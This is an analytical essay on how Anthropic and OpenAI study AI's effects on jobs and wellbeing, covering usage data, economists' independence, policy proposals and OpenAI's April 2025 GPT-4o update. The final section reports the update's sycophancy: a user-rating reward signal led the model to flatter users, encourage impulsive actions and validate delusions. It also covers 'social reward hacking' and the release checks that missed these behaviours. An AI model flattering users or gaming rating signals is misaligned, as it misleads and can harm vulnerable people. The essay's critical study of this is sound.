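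Claude decided more for itself in Claude Code, a tool for programmers, even when people used it to write something other than code. A typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion in the chat app and Cowork, compared with a single human instruction in Claude Code. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decided for itself, the average gap between the products was 0.37 points. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when doing the same tasks, and the rest came from differences in what they were making.

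The team also compared survey answers from about 9,700 users with their usage records, sampling up to 20 sessions per person. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job in that time, but over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%.

People who handed whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding work. This might mean that delegation makes people more productive, or just that enthusiasts delegate more. Anthropic found much the same pattern after controlling for how long people had used Claude, but it can't rule out the second explanation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the finding, which comes from an unrepresentative sample. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared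 with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women.

### What usage data cannot show about employment

The index classifies tasks rather than the people who bring them, so the restaurant owner's request in the example above would be counted as marketing. This mismatch seems common, since managers made up 23% of the survey's respondents but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions.

Nobody can tell from a transcript whether Claude replaced anyone, either. The index would record the same conversation whether the owner would otherwise have hired a copywriter, written a worse advertisement alone, or not advertised at all. It also leaves out people who use only other companies' models and people who lost work because somebody else used Claude. Anthropic accepts that the effect on the economy will have to show up in figures such as employment and productivity as well as in its own records.

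Anthropic's economists have also tried to fill the gap with interviews. For *Working with AI* (2026), they conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Participants described few layoffs but less hiring, an effect that chat records could not have revealed. These companies are not a representative sample of employers, and people may be reluctant to talk about layoffs to the company that sold them the software. But the result is unflattering to Anthropic, which makes it more believable.

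Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has compared usage data with official employment statistics. He found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers in jobs with many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). This is more reassuring about layoffs than about hiring, because US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so the comparison leaves out graduates who have never had one.

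### Amodei's forecast

McCrory's analysis appeared in July 2026, fourteen months after Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He also said unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years and urged companies and governments to stop "sugarcoating" the danger.

Amodei's emphasis has changed several times since then, as Lichtenberg describes. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he again said that significant, lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

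McCrory had so far seen no significant effect on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and he did not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year. He pointed out that Claude does not do all the tasks of any occupation on the US Labor Department's list, and that complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its errors.

Lichtenberg's headline that Amodei is wrong is premature. Amodei's five years run until May 2030, and McCrory's prediction only goes to mid-2027. If McCrory is right, Amodei's figure could still come true in the nearly three years that follow, though the faster versions of the forecast would have failed. The disagreement shows that Anthropic's head of economics can publicly contradict its chief executive, but McCrory's message was the more comforting one. Publishing a worse forecast than Amodei's would be stronger evidence of the team's independence.

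### What Anthropic asks of governments

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework for the United States. Brookings, a think tank, called it the first such framework from a leading AI developer. Anthropic had earlier circulated policy ideas from others, with a note that they were not necessarily its own positions. The framework sets out the policies the company itself wants at three levels of unemployment.

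| Unemployment rate | What Anthropic proposes |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, partly funded with shares in AI companies; insurance that tops up the pay of displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs; training grants; tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Automatic extensions of unemployment benefits; payments for people who have exhausted them; help for the worst-hit industries; rules and incentives to manage the pace of displacement |
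| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support. Basic income, public wealth funds and taxes on AI use are possibilities that Anthropic is not yet ready to advocate |

US unemployment was 4.3% when Anthropic published the framework (Fortune, 2026). The US labour force is about 170 million people, so a rate of 10% would mean nearly ten million more people out of work. Anthropic would support rules to slow displacement only if unemployment reached about 10%, the low end of Amodei's forecast. The framework does not specify which historical peak it means, so it is unclear where a rate of 20% would fall within it. Unemployment reached about 15% in 2020 and about 25% in 1933.

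The unemployment rate is familiar and regularly published, but it misses people who stop looking for work and those who keep their jobs on lower pay. Anthropic recognises this and recommends watching wages, underemployment and the share of national income that goes to workers, though it does not set triggers for any of them.

Anthropic proposes that AI labs, itself included, be required to report on how customers use their models and on the effects on workers. That requirement would fill part of the gap that the EU's Code of Practice and SB 53 leave. The company also wants a small government unit to track AI's spread through the economy and warn of trouble early.

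### What Anthropic binds itself to

Anthropic's commitments are mostly financial. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* promises $200 million for outside research on economic policies and $150 million for an early-career fellowship programme. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says the research will include ways for employers to shape AI's effect on their workers. Anthropic also promises to help business customers train their staff and says it will pay its "fair share" of future costs, but it doesn't name a sum or a tax rate.

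Anthropic is right that voluntary action can't replace a government response. If $350 million were divided among ten million newly unemployed people, each would get $35. The money isn't meant for benefits, though, and good research on retraining might be worth far more than it costs.

The framework does not commit Anthropic to delay a model, raise its price or limit its use at any level of unemployment. Anthropic's reason resembles the argument in its release policy: a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market to those that do not". By this reasoning, any restriction would have to apply to every company.

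This argument is stronger for jobs than for weapons, because employers who can't get one model can buy another, while a lab that prevents its own model from helping a terrorist removes at least one source of help. Even so, the release policy includes safeguards that Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do, and specifies when it would wait for safety reasons. Anthropic could make similar conditional promises about employment, such as staggering the launch of an office agent if its main competitors did the same.

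Amodei has since said that AI deployment may need to slow down because of the risks to employment, according to 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), a brief report by a Chinese financial news service on 7 December. He still opposed a pause by the US industry alone. The chief executive's statement is not a company rule, but he is one of the two people who would propose changes to the release policy.

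### Access and dependence

The best argument for studying social effects inside a lab is access. Anthropic says its institute has information that only builders of frontier systems possess. Outside economists can survey workers, but they can't link the answers to respondents' conversations with Claude, as Anthropic did. They also have to wait for the company to tell them what a new model can do.

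Working inside the company also saves researchers time. The study of personal guidance used conversations from March and April 2026, and by 30 April Anthropic could report results from models trained using the study's findings. A university team would have had to obtain the data, publish a paper and then persuade Anthropic to act on it.

The main objection is that the researchers depend on the company they study. Anthropic pays them and controls the data, and it could decide not to publish a damaging result. It has been publicly traded since November 2026, so a report that Claude was eliminating jobs could affect the share price and attract regulators. But investors might read the same report as proof that the product works. Researchers could therefore feel pressure either to play down the effects on jobs or to exaggerate what Claude can do.

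Anthropic takes this kind of conflict seriously for catastrophic risks. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, an organisation that reviews a Risk Report may not have a financial interest in the company, and the same rule applies to the individual reviewers and their superiors. Those individuals also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. The institute's economists could not meet these requirements because they work for Anthropic. Their research can still be honest, but outsiders have to take more of it on trust.

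The $200 million fund will bring in more outside researchers, but they too will depend on Anthropic's money. Anthropic would come closer to the rule for Risk Reports if it let economists with no stake in the company examine the data behind the index and publish their conclusions without its approval. It has not offered this in its Economic Policy Framework or in the announcement of the institute.

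## OpenAI's economists and the dispute over publishing bad news

OpenAI's economists also depend on the company they study, which has led to a public dispute. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about research suggesting that AI could harm the economy. OpenAI denied suppressing anything. Signed statements support part of the story, but the most serious allegations come from people WIRED did not name.

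### From AGI Readiness to a chief economist

Until October 2024, OpenAI's economists belonged to the AGI Readiness team. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced his resignation and the team's breakup in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. The economists, whom Pamela Mishkin had led, moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and their colleagues went to other teams.

Fortune (2024) treated the breakup as a further sign of OpenAI's shifting focus on safety. The breakup also gave the economists a more senior boss. OpenAI (2024) had announced Chatterji's appointment on 22 October. The job was both to lead research on AI's economic impacts and to make sure "its benefits are widely distributed".

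The economists may have moved further from release decisions. According to Brundage, the teams he led started OpenAI's programme of testing by outside experts and drove its first several system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Policy researchers therefore once shaped how OpenAI released its models, but Brundage does not describe the economists' part in this.

Brundage also wrote that it had become hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. Later news stories quoted that remark as early evidence of censorship but left out most of his explanation. He blamed OpenAI's high profile, which led many people to review its publications from different angles. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's own rules, but he felt the constraints had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and to be believed when he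 warned that AI was advancing quickly, since people often dismiss such warnings from companies as hype.

### Cunningham's departure and the WIRED report

Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises the WIRED report, he described in his farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* changes this to the harsher "propaganda arm", which is apparently not Cunningham's phrase.

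Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded on the company's internal Slack that he was not against talking about hard subjects. But he wrote that OpenAI was "not just a research institution" and had itself put AI into the world, so people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes". By Landymore's account, Kwon wanted the company to "build solutions" as well as publish research.

The evidence for each part of the story varies.

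| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI split up AGI Readiness and moved its economists under Chatterji | Brundage's signed post |
| Cunningham no longer works at OpenAI | His own website |
| Cunningham warned of a "de facto advocacy arm" | An internal message, as WIRED's sources described it |
| Kwon wrote that OpenAI must "take agency for the outcomes" | A Slack message that WIRED saw |
| OpenAI became more guarded about negative findings | Four unnamed sources |
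| OpenAI has expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji | A named spokesperson, Rob Friedlander |

Both accounts of the WIRED report link at least two departures to the alleged censorship. Neither names the second person to leave or quotes their reasons, and neither identifies a study that OpenAI blocked, delayed or rewrote.

Friedlander's reply does not settle the matter either, because a team can grow while its managers become more selective about what it publishes. An economist who had worked with OpenAI told WIRED anonymously that the company increasingly published work that glorified its own technology. Outsiders can at least partly check that charge.

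Other technology companies have had similar disputes. In December 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google employees. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said the company had fired her. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* came out a few months later, so readers could judge Google's objections for themselves. In 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team but kept a central Office of Responsible AI, and Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to work on generative AI products. Those closures affected people who worked with product teams on the design of AI systems, whereas OpenAI's economists kept their jobs and their team grew.

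### Could the 2025 studies have shown job losses?

OpenAI published two prominent studies of AI and work in September 2025, the month Cunningham left. Cunningham co-wrote one of them, *How People Use ChatGPT*. Cunningham's website lists six co-authors, including Chatterji and Zoë Hitzig, who has since joined the Anthropic Institute.

The study covers consumer accounts. Software classified more than a million messages by topic and purpose, so no researcher had to read them. Almost 80% of conversations concerned practical guidance, finding information or writing. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%. Writing was the most common use at work, and about two thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to change text the user had supplied.

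Like Anthropic's usage data, these messages could not show whether anyone had lost a job. The sample also excluded business accounts, through which employers are more likely to reorganise work on a large scale.

Chatterji nevertheless drew a conclusion about jobs. Route Fifty's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025) reports that he told a conference in October 2025 that the company was finding AI to be more of a complement to workers. The study shows that many people use ChatGPT for help with their own tasks, but it cannot show what happened to people who used to do those tasks for them. Chatterji's optimistic reading is probably the best support in the 2025 public record for the charge of advocacy, though he limited it to what the team was finding "right now".

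The second study, GDPval, tested how well models do professional work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a care plan. OpenAI, quoted in Gizmodo, said it took the occupations from the industries that contribute most to gross domestic product. For a subset of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half the comparisons.

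GDPval measures what a model can do, so, like the usage study, it could not show job losses. It was also limited to tasks with clear instructions and a single attempt, while professionals spend much of their day finding out what a client wants. But OpenAI hardly played down the threat to jobs by publishing the results, which a lawyer could read as a warning even if an investor would welcome them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 performed best, so OpenAI was willing to publish a result that favoured a competitor.

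Economists would need to follow employers over time to detect job losses, comparing those that adopted AI with similar ones that did not. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* describes an attempt by the payments company Ramp and the data firm Revelio Labs. They found that heavy users of AI increased their staff by 10% to 12% relative to similar firms that adopted it more slowly. Two Harvard researchers, Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini, replied that growing firms may spend more on everything, including AI. OpenAI knows which companies buy its products and could attempt a similar study, but it would face the same difficulty.

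### What the economists published in 2026

The team addressed job losses directly in April 2026. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorts 921 US occupations by whether AI can do a meaningful share of the work, whether the work still needs a person for legal, physical or personal reasons, and whether customers will buy enough extra to keep everyone employed if AI makes the service cheaper.

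The last question depends on elasticity, the percentage change in demand when a price changes by 1%. Suppose AI reduces the labour needed for each set of accounts by 10%, and the price also falls by 10%. If customers then buy 5% more bookkeeping, employment falls to 94.5% of its old level (1.05 × 0.90). If they buy 15% more, employment rises to 103.5%.

| Category | Share of jobs | Examples | Index of current ChatGPT use | Unemployment, early 2024 to early 2026 |
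|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers | 23.8 | 3.3% to 3.6% |
| Will reorganise, and may shrink | 24% | Lawyers, accountants | 14.9 | 2.9% to 3.2% |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | Tutors, financial advisers | 22.7 | 3.5% to 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | Electricians, plumbers | 6.4 | 4.5% to 5.1% |

Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) presented these results as fairly reassuring. A gloomier headline would have been just as accurate, because the two categories in which employment might fall together cover 42% of jobs, or about 63 million people. Richmond stresses that the categories are not forecasts of job losses, but a company determined to hide bad news would probably not have published these figures.

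The method has serious weaknesses, several of which the report acknowledges. Nobody has measured elasticity for most occupations, so Richmond asked OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 to estimate it. The estimates for teachers were roughly half the figure from a Wisconsin study. The measure of which tasks AI could do comes from research published in 2023, long before current models existed.

Richmond also argues that usage data support the classification, because people use ChatGPT much more for tasks in high-risk jobs than for tasks in jobs facing less change. But they use it almost as much for tasks in jobs that could grow, so heavy use doesn't indicate whether an occupation will gain or lose workers. The boundaries between the categories are also uncertain, since Axios gives software developers as an example of jobs that could grow, while OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists them among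 those that will reorganise.

Unemployment rose most in the jobs least exposed to AI. But this comparison, like Peter McCrory's analysis at Anthropic, omits graduates who have never had a job. OpenAI acknowledges that AI's effects may appear first in hiring, entry-level opportunities or wages, which these unemployment figures don't measure.

In July, *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) examined more than 800,000 work messages from US users whose occupations OpenAI knew. It classed 61.5% as generic work (such as writing emails), 21.8% as part of the user's own occupation and 16.8% as tasks from another occupation. The paper emphasises that tasks from another occupation made up 43.5% of the non-generic messages.

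Chin and Richmond give the example of a salesperson who used to hand customer data to an analyst and can now explore it alone. The report's subtitle describes this as "expanding what people do at work". The analyst, who no longer receives that request, does not appear in the data. Chin and Richmond do caution that their figures don't show which occupations will gain or lose jobs. A follow-up, OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), found that some of the tasks people took on from other occupations became a regular part of how they used AI.

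The team's June paper on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is closer to the company's commercial interests. *How agents are transforming work* (2026) presents OpenAI's staff as an early example of a wider change. In the month studied, 98% of them used Codex, compared with 17% of users at other organisations and 1% of individual users. Windfall Trust objects that OpenAI measured work mainly in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, although agents can use more tokens without getting more done. It also doubts that other firms can copy a workforce of AI enthusiasts with unlimited access. The paper did include a less cheerful finding, that early-career workers used Codex least.

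The team's undated account of its approach lists layoffs among the subjects it studies. So the team does publish on job losses, and did so more directly in 2026 than in 2025. This could mean that the original charge was exaggerated, or that OpenAI became more open after WIRED reported it. The published reports don't show which explanation is right, because any work that managers stopped would not appear in them.

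### Terms for outside economists

OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange could provide a better check, because the people it funds have jobs elsewhere. OpenAI offers each project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to approved usage data under a confidentiality agreement (OpenAI, 2026). Its suggested questions include which occupations are losing jobs and how AI changes employers' demand for new staff. OpenAI lists fourteen researchers or teams in the first group, including Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Edward Miguel of Berkeley.

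Researchers design and analyse their studies independently, but to publish they must go through "the agreed OpenAI review path", which covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". A privacy check is necessary when a study uses people's conversations. "Appropriate context" is vaguer, and could mean anything from adding a footnote to softening a conclusion. The call for proposals doesn't specify whether OpenAI can refuse permission to publish, or what happens if it and the researchers disagree.

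OpenAI judges applications to a separate programme on teenage development partly on whether they can produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable" to AI companies. It could add the same criterion to the Exchange's terms, along with a deadline after which economists may publish without its agreement.

At METR, the nonprofit evaluator where he now works, Cunningham has more freedom but less access to data. In 2026 he and several colleagues modelled whether AI could speed up its own development. According to Windfall Trust, the group called on AI labs to release more data on computing power and staff numbers so that it could improve its estimates.

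### What OpenAI has asked governments to do

OpenAI's policy staff have been more openly promotional than its economists. In a September paper on jobs, OpenAI (2025) called the physical infrastructure for AI "a jobs engine all by itself" and noted that most Americans work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. That is a normal argument for a company to make to politicians. But OpenAI also files some of its economists' reports under "Global Affairs", its label for policy work, which makes it harder for readers to tell research from advocacy.

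By April 2026, OpenAI was asking for much larger changes. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduces a 13-page set of proposals, which OpenAI says drew more than 400 responses. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that the proposals include taxes on automated labour, a public wealth fund that pays dividends to citizens, a four-day week, and benefits that start automatically when conditions worsen. Altman described the document as a starting point.

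Angelo (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants to shift taxation from labour to capital, partly through higher taxes on corporate income. The practical reason is that if companies replace employees with software, governments lose income and payroll taxes just as more people need help.

These proposals are hard to reconcile with a simple policy of hiding bad news, since a company that expected no serious disruption would have little reason to ask for an automatic safety net. Some would also benefit OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for faster development of the electricity grid, which it needs for its data centres.

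Altman later talked with Senator Bernie Sanders about a public stake in AI companies, Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*. Under that plan, the companies' shares would go into a wealth fund, which, unlike a request for better unemployment insurance, would cost OpenAI's shareholders something.

### Does a duty to fix problems justify waiting?

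Kwon was right to suggest in the message that a company whose product contributes to a fall in graduate hiring has a duty to do more than publish the finding. A university economist who finds that AI is causing this can publish the result and move on to another project. Many of the developers in the interview studies thought that dealing with such effects was someone else's job, a view Kwon rejected, at least for OpenAI as a whole.

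It doesn't follow that OpenAI should withhold a finding until it has a solution, and the quoted parts of the message don't include that claim. But an employee could easily read the message that way when a senior executive sends it just after a colleague has resigned over publishing. A manager might then ask for a policy proposal with every worrying result, and results without one would go unpublished.

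Someone who finds a security flaw in a program usually tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix, which makes sense because publishing the flaw would help attackers. That reason for waiting doesn't apply to news that firms are hiring fewer bookkeepers, which mostly helps people who can still change their plans. If 20,000 students a year start bookkeeping courses and OpenAI holds back a reliable warning for two years, 40,000 students enrol without it.

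The argument for delay is stronger when a result may be wrong. A mistaken forecast from OpenAI could put students off a good career, and readers might give it extra weight because the company has data that nobody else can see. This risk justifies careful checking and outside review, for good news as much as bad. But it justifies delay only until the checking is done, which can happen long before anyone finds a solution to unemployment.

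OpenAI also can't carry out most of the remedies itself. Only governments can extend unemployment benefits or change taxes, and they need evidence before they act. If the company kept its findings private while it looked for solutions, it would be withholding evidence from the policymakers most able to provide them. It would also be deciding when the public should hear about harm from its own product, and it has a large financial interest in that decision.

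A company that takes agency for outcomes could also act through its own products, for example by pricing an office agent differently, introducing it more slowly, or giving labour authorities advance notice of what it can do. In the foreword to the April report, Chatterji echoed Kwon by calling the transition "a force we can shape, not simply observe". The ways he listed to shape it were releasing data, publishing policy ideas, and continuing to develop and deploy more advanced models that are easier to use. He did not mention changing a model or its launch in response to the economists' findings.

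## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a social effect that release tests missed

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Some OpenAI researchers had been studying how people become emotionally attached to the chatbot, but the tests an update had to pass did not include their work. OpenAI published two fairly candid accounts of the mistake, with enough detail to follow the decision almost step by step.

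### What OpenAI's researchers had found

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that OpenAI first studied emotional use of ChatGPT because of a more lifelike voice mode it announced in May 2024. OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab, and together they released two linked papers in March 2025.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to search more than three million conversations for 25 signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The team also surveyed 4,076 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for three months. Most of these heavy users showed the signs rarely or never, but a small group, which an average across all users would have hidden,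 showed them in more than half of their conversations.

The other paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports a randomised trial. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice). Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28 minutes.

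By the end of the study, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the time of year, such as the holidays, might explain both changes. For the same amount of use, people with a voice version were less lonely and less dependent on ChatGPT than people with text, though this advantage shrank with long daily use. With either version, people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more.

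The trial can't show that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers chose only the voice and the topic at random, and participants decided for themselves how far to go beyond five minutes. People with less social contact at the start used the chatbot a little more (a correlation of −0.09). People who used it more tended to lose more social contact (−0.22), and the link remained when Fang and colleagues controlled for people's starting levels. But a break-up during the month, for example, could have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations. The link is also modest. Squaring −0.22 gives about 0.05, so usage accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in how much people's social contact changed.

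Phang and colleagues also described a danger they called social reward hacking, in which an AI exploits human social cues, such as sycophancy and mirroring, to get better ratings from users. About a month later, OpenAI released a model with much the same problem.

### How thumbs-up ratings entered the training

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes these updates. The relevant stage is reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, and another whether it is safe. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

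The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could favour flattery. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user plans to put their savings into a doubtful business. A candid answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.4 from the signal based on user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. The model is then rewarded for flattery, even though nobody decided that it should flatter people and both signals measure something useful. OpenAI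 has not published its real weights.

Besides the change involving ratings, the update altered how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Phang and colleagues had similarly urged researchers to look beyond single conversations.

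### Four kinds of check, none of them for flattery

The update went through four kinds of checks before release. None of them measured flattery, although OpenAI's rules for its models' behavior discouraged it.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update | Measured flattery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good | No |
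| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it was slightly off | No, though testers could notice it |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure | No |
| Live comparison with a small group of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it | No, and ratings could reward it |

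OpenAI admits that it had no release test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. It was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but this research had not "become part of the deployment process".

That research might have helped, because six of the classifiers in the study with MIT examined the chatbot's side of the conversation, and OpenAI could have run them on the live comparison. The classifiers were designed to detect signs of emotional closeness, so they might well have missed praise for a bad business plan. But if the new version had scored much higher than the old one, the testers would have had a number to support their unease.

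Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a different account from The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. In that account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about a model "too eager to keep the conversation going" and to validate the user. The two accounts could both be true if the testers described flattery without calling it sycophancy. Still, a warning in the quoted words should have been fairly easy to understand.

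OpenAI then chose to rely on the favourable results rather than the testers' impressions. It says it launched the update because users liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an account reprinted in Khaleej Times, cites four employees who said that users of this version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to return every day. A higher daily return rate doesn't show whether people come back because the product is useful or because it flatters them.

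### The withdrawal

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as they wanted. That night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

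According to OpenAI, the update flattered people, encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled anger. Restoring the earlier version from March did not entirely solve the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that this version was also sycophantic. That would explain why Sam Altman and other leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

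OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch, to add tests for sycophancy, and to block a release over problems such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment. It made these changes in its general safety review rather than in the Preparedness Framework, whose five criteria sycophancy would probably not have met. So a company can consider a social effect in its release decisions without rewriting its safety framework.

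The company also wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus". Yet four of its researchers had just published a study of emotional use. This is the clearest evidence in the case that the people deciding on the release either did not know of the findings or did not think them relevant.

### How many people might be affected?

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentages of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress or attachment, but it didn't give the total number of weekly users. The table applies these percentages to both the April total of 500 million, which was out of date by October, and the 800 million that Altman announced that month. For example, 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million.

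| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | If 500 million users | If 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent (explicit indicators) | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows could count some people more than once, because the same person can show more than one sign. Out of 800 million users, between 1.2 million and 2.96 million show at least one sign. The lower figure assumes the groups overlap completely, and the higher one assumes they don't overlap at all. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* refers to potentially millions of users with signs of emotional reliance, which is more than these figures support.

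The percentages are uncertain because software that looks for something so rare will wrongly flag many users. Suppose 500 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software flags 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of the other users, that adds about 300 people. The total is about 700 in a million, or 0.07%, which matches OpenAI's figure, but three in seven of those flagged are mistakes and 100 real cases are missed. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially, but it gives no margin of error.

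OpenAI's estimates show that a very small percentage of ChatGPT's users can be more people than live in a large city, and that how a model answers those people matters. They don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. A flagged conversation is not a diagnosis, and among hundreds of millions of users, some would be in crisis whatever the chatbot said. The estimates also don't measure the harm done by the April update, because OpenAI made them six months later, when ChatGPT was running a different model.

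Families have sued OpenAI over such answers. In one wrongful-death suit concerning an American teenager, the company denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. More generally, OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and named long conversations as an area to improve.

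### Emotional reliance becomes a release test

OpenAI had no release test for emotional reliance when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, more than three months after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. It created one for an update that October. The test uses difficult cases, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, and another model grades the answers against OpenAI's policy on unhealthy attachment. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the October model gave acceptable answers 97.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the August model. The August score shows a large weakness that OpenAI had not measured before the launch, although with cases this hard it does not mean that the model failed in half of ordinary conversations.

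More than 170 clinicians helped with this work, for instance by writing ideal answers and rating the chatbot's responses. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. That is enough agreement to build a useful test, though reasonable experts would have marked some answers differently.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety testing for future models, and it has largely done so. By May 2026, when it released GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI was using simulated conversations, in which software plays a difficult user and reacts to what the model writes. A grader checks every answer rather than only the last one, which should reveal a model whose answers start well but get worse as the conversation goes on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, used the same method and reported that Astra did better than its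 predecessor on emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from 26 October, still lists these simulated mental health tests.

OpenAI said that GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy, so it was presumably measuring sycophancy by August 2025. But the safety report for a ChatGPT update a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has no section on it. Tests for emotional reliance and delusions cover some of the most dangerous kinds of sycophancy, though probably not excessive praise for a business plan.

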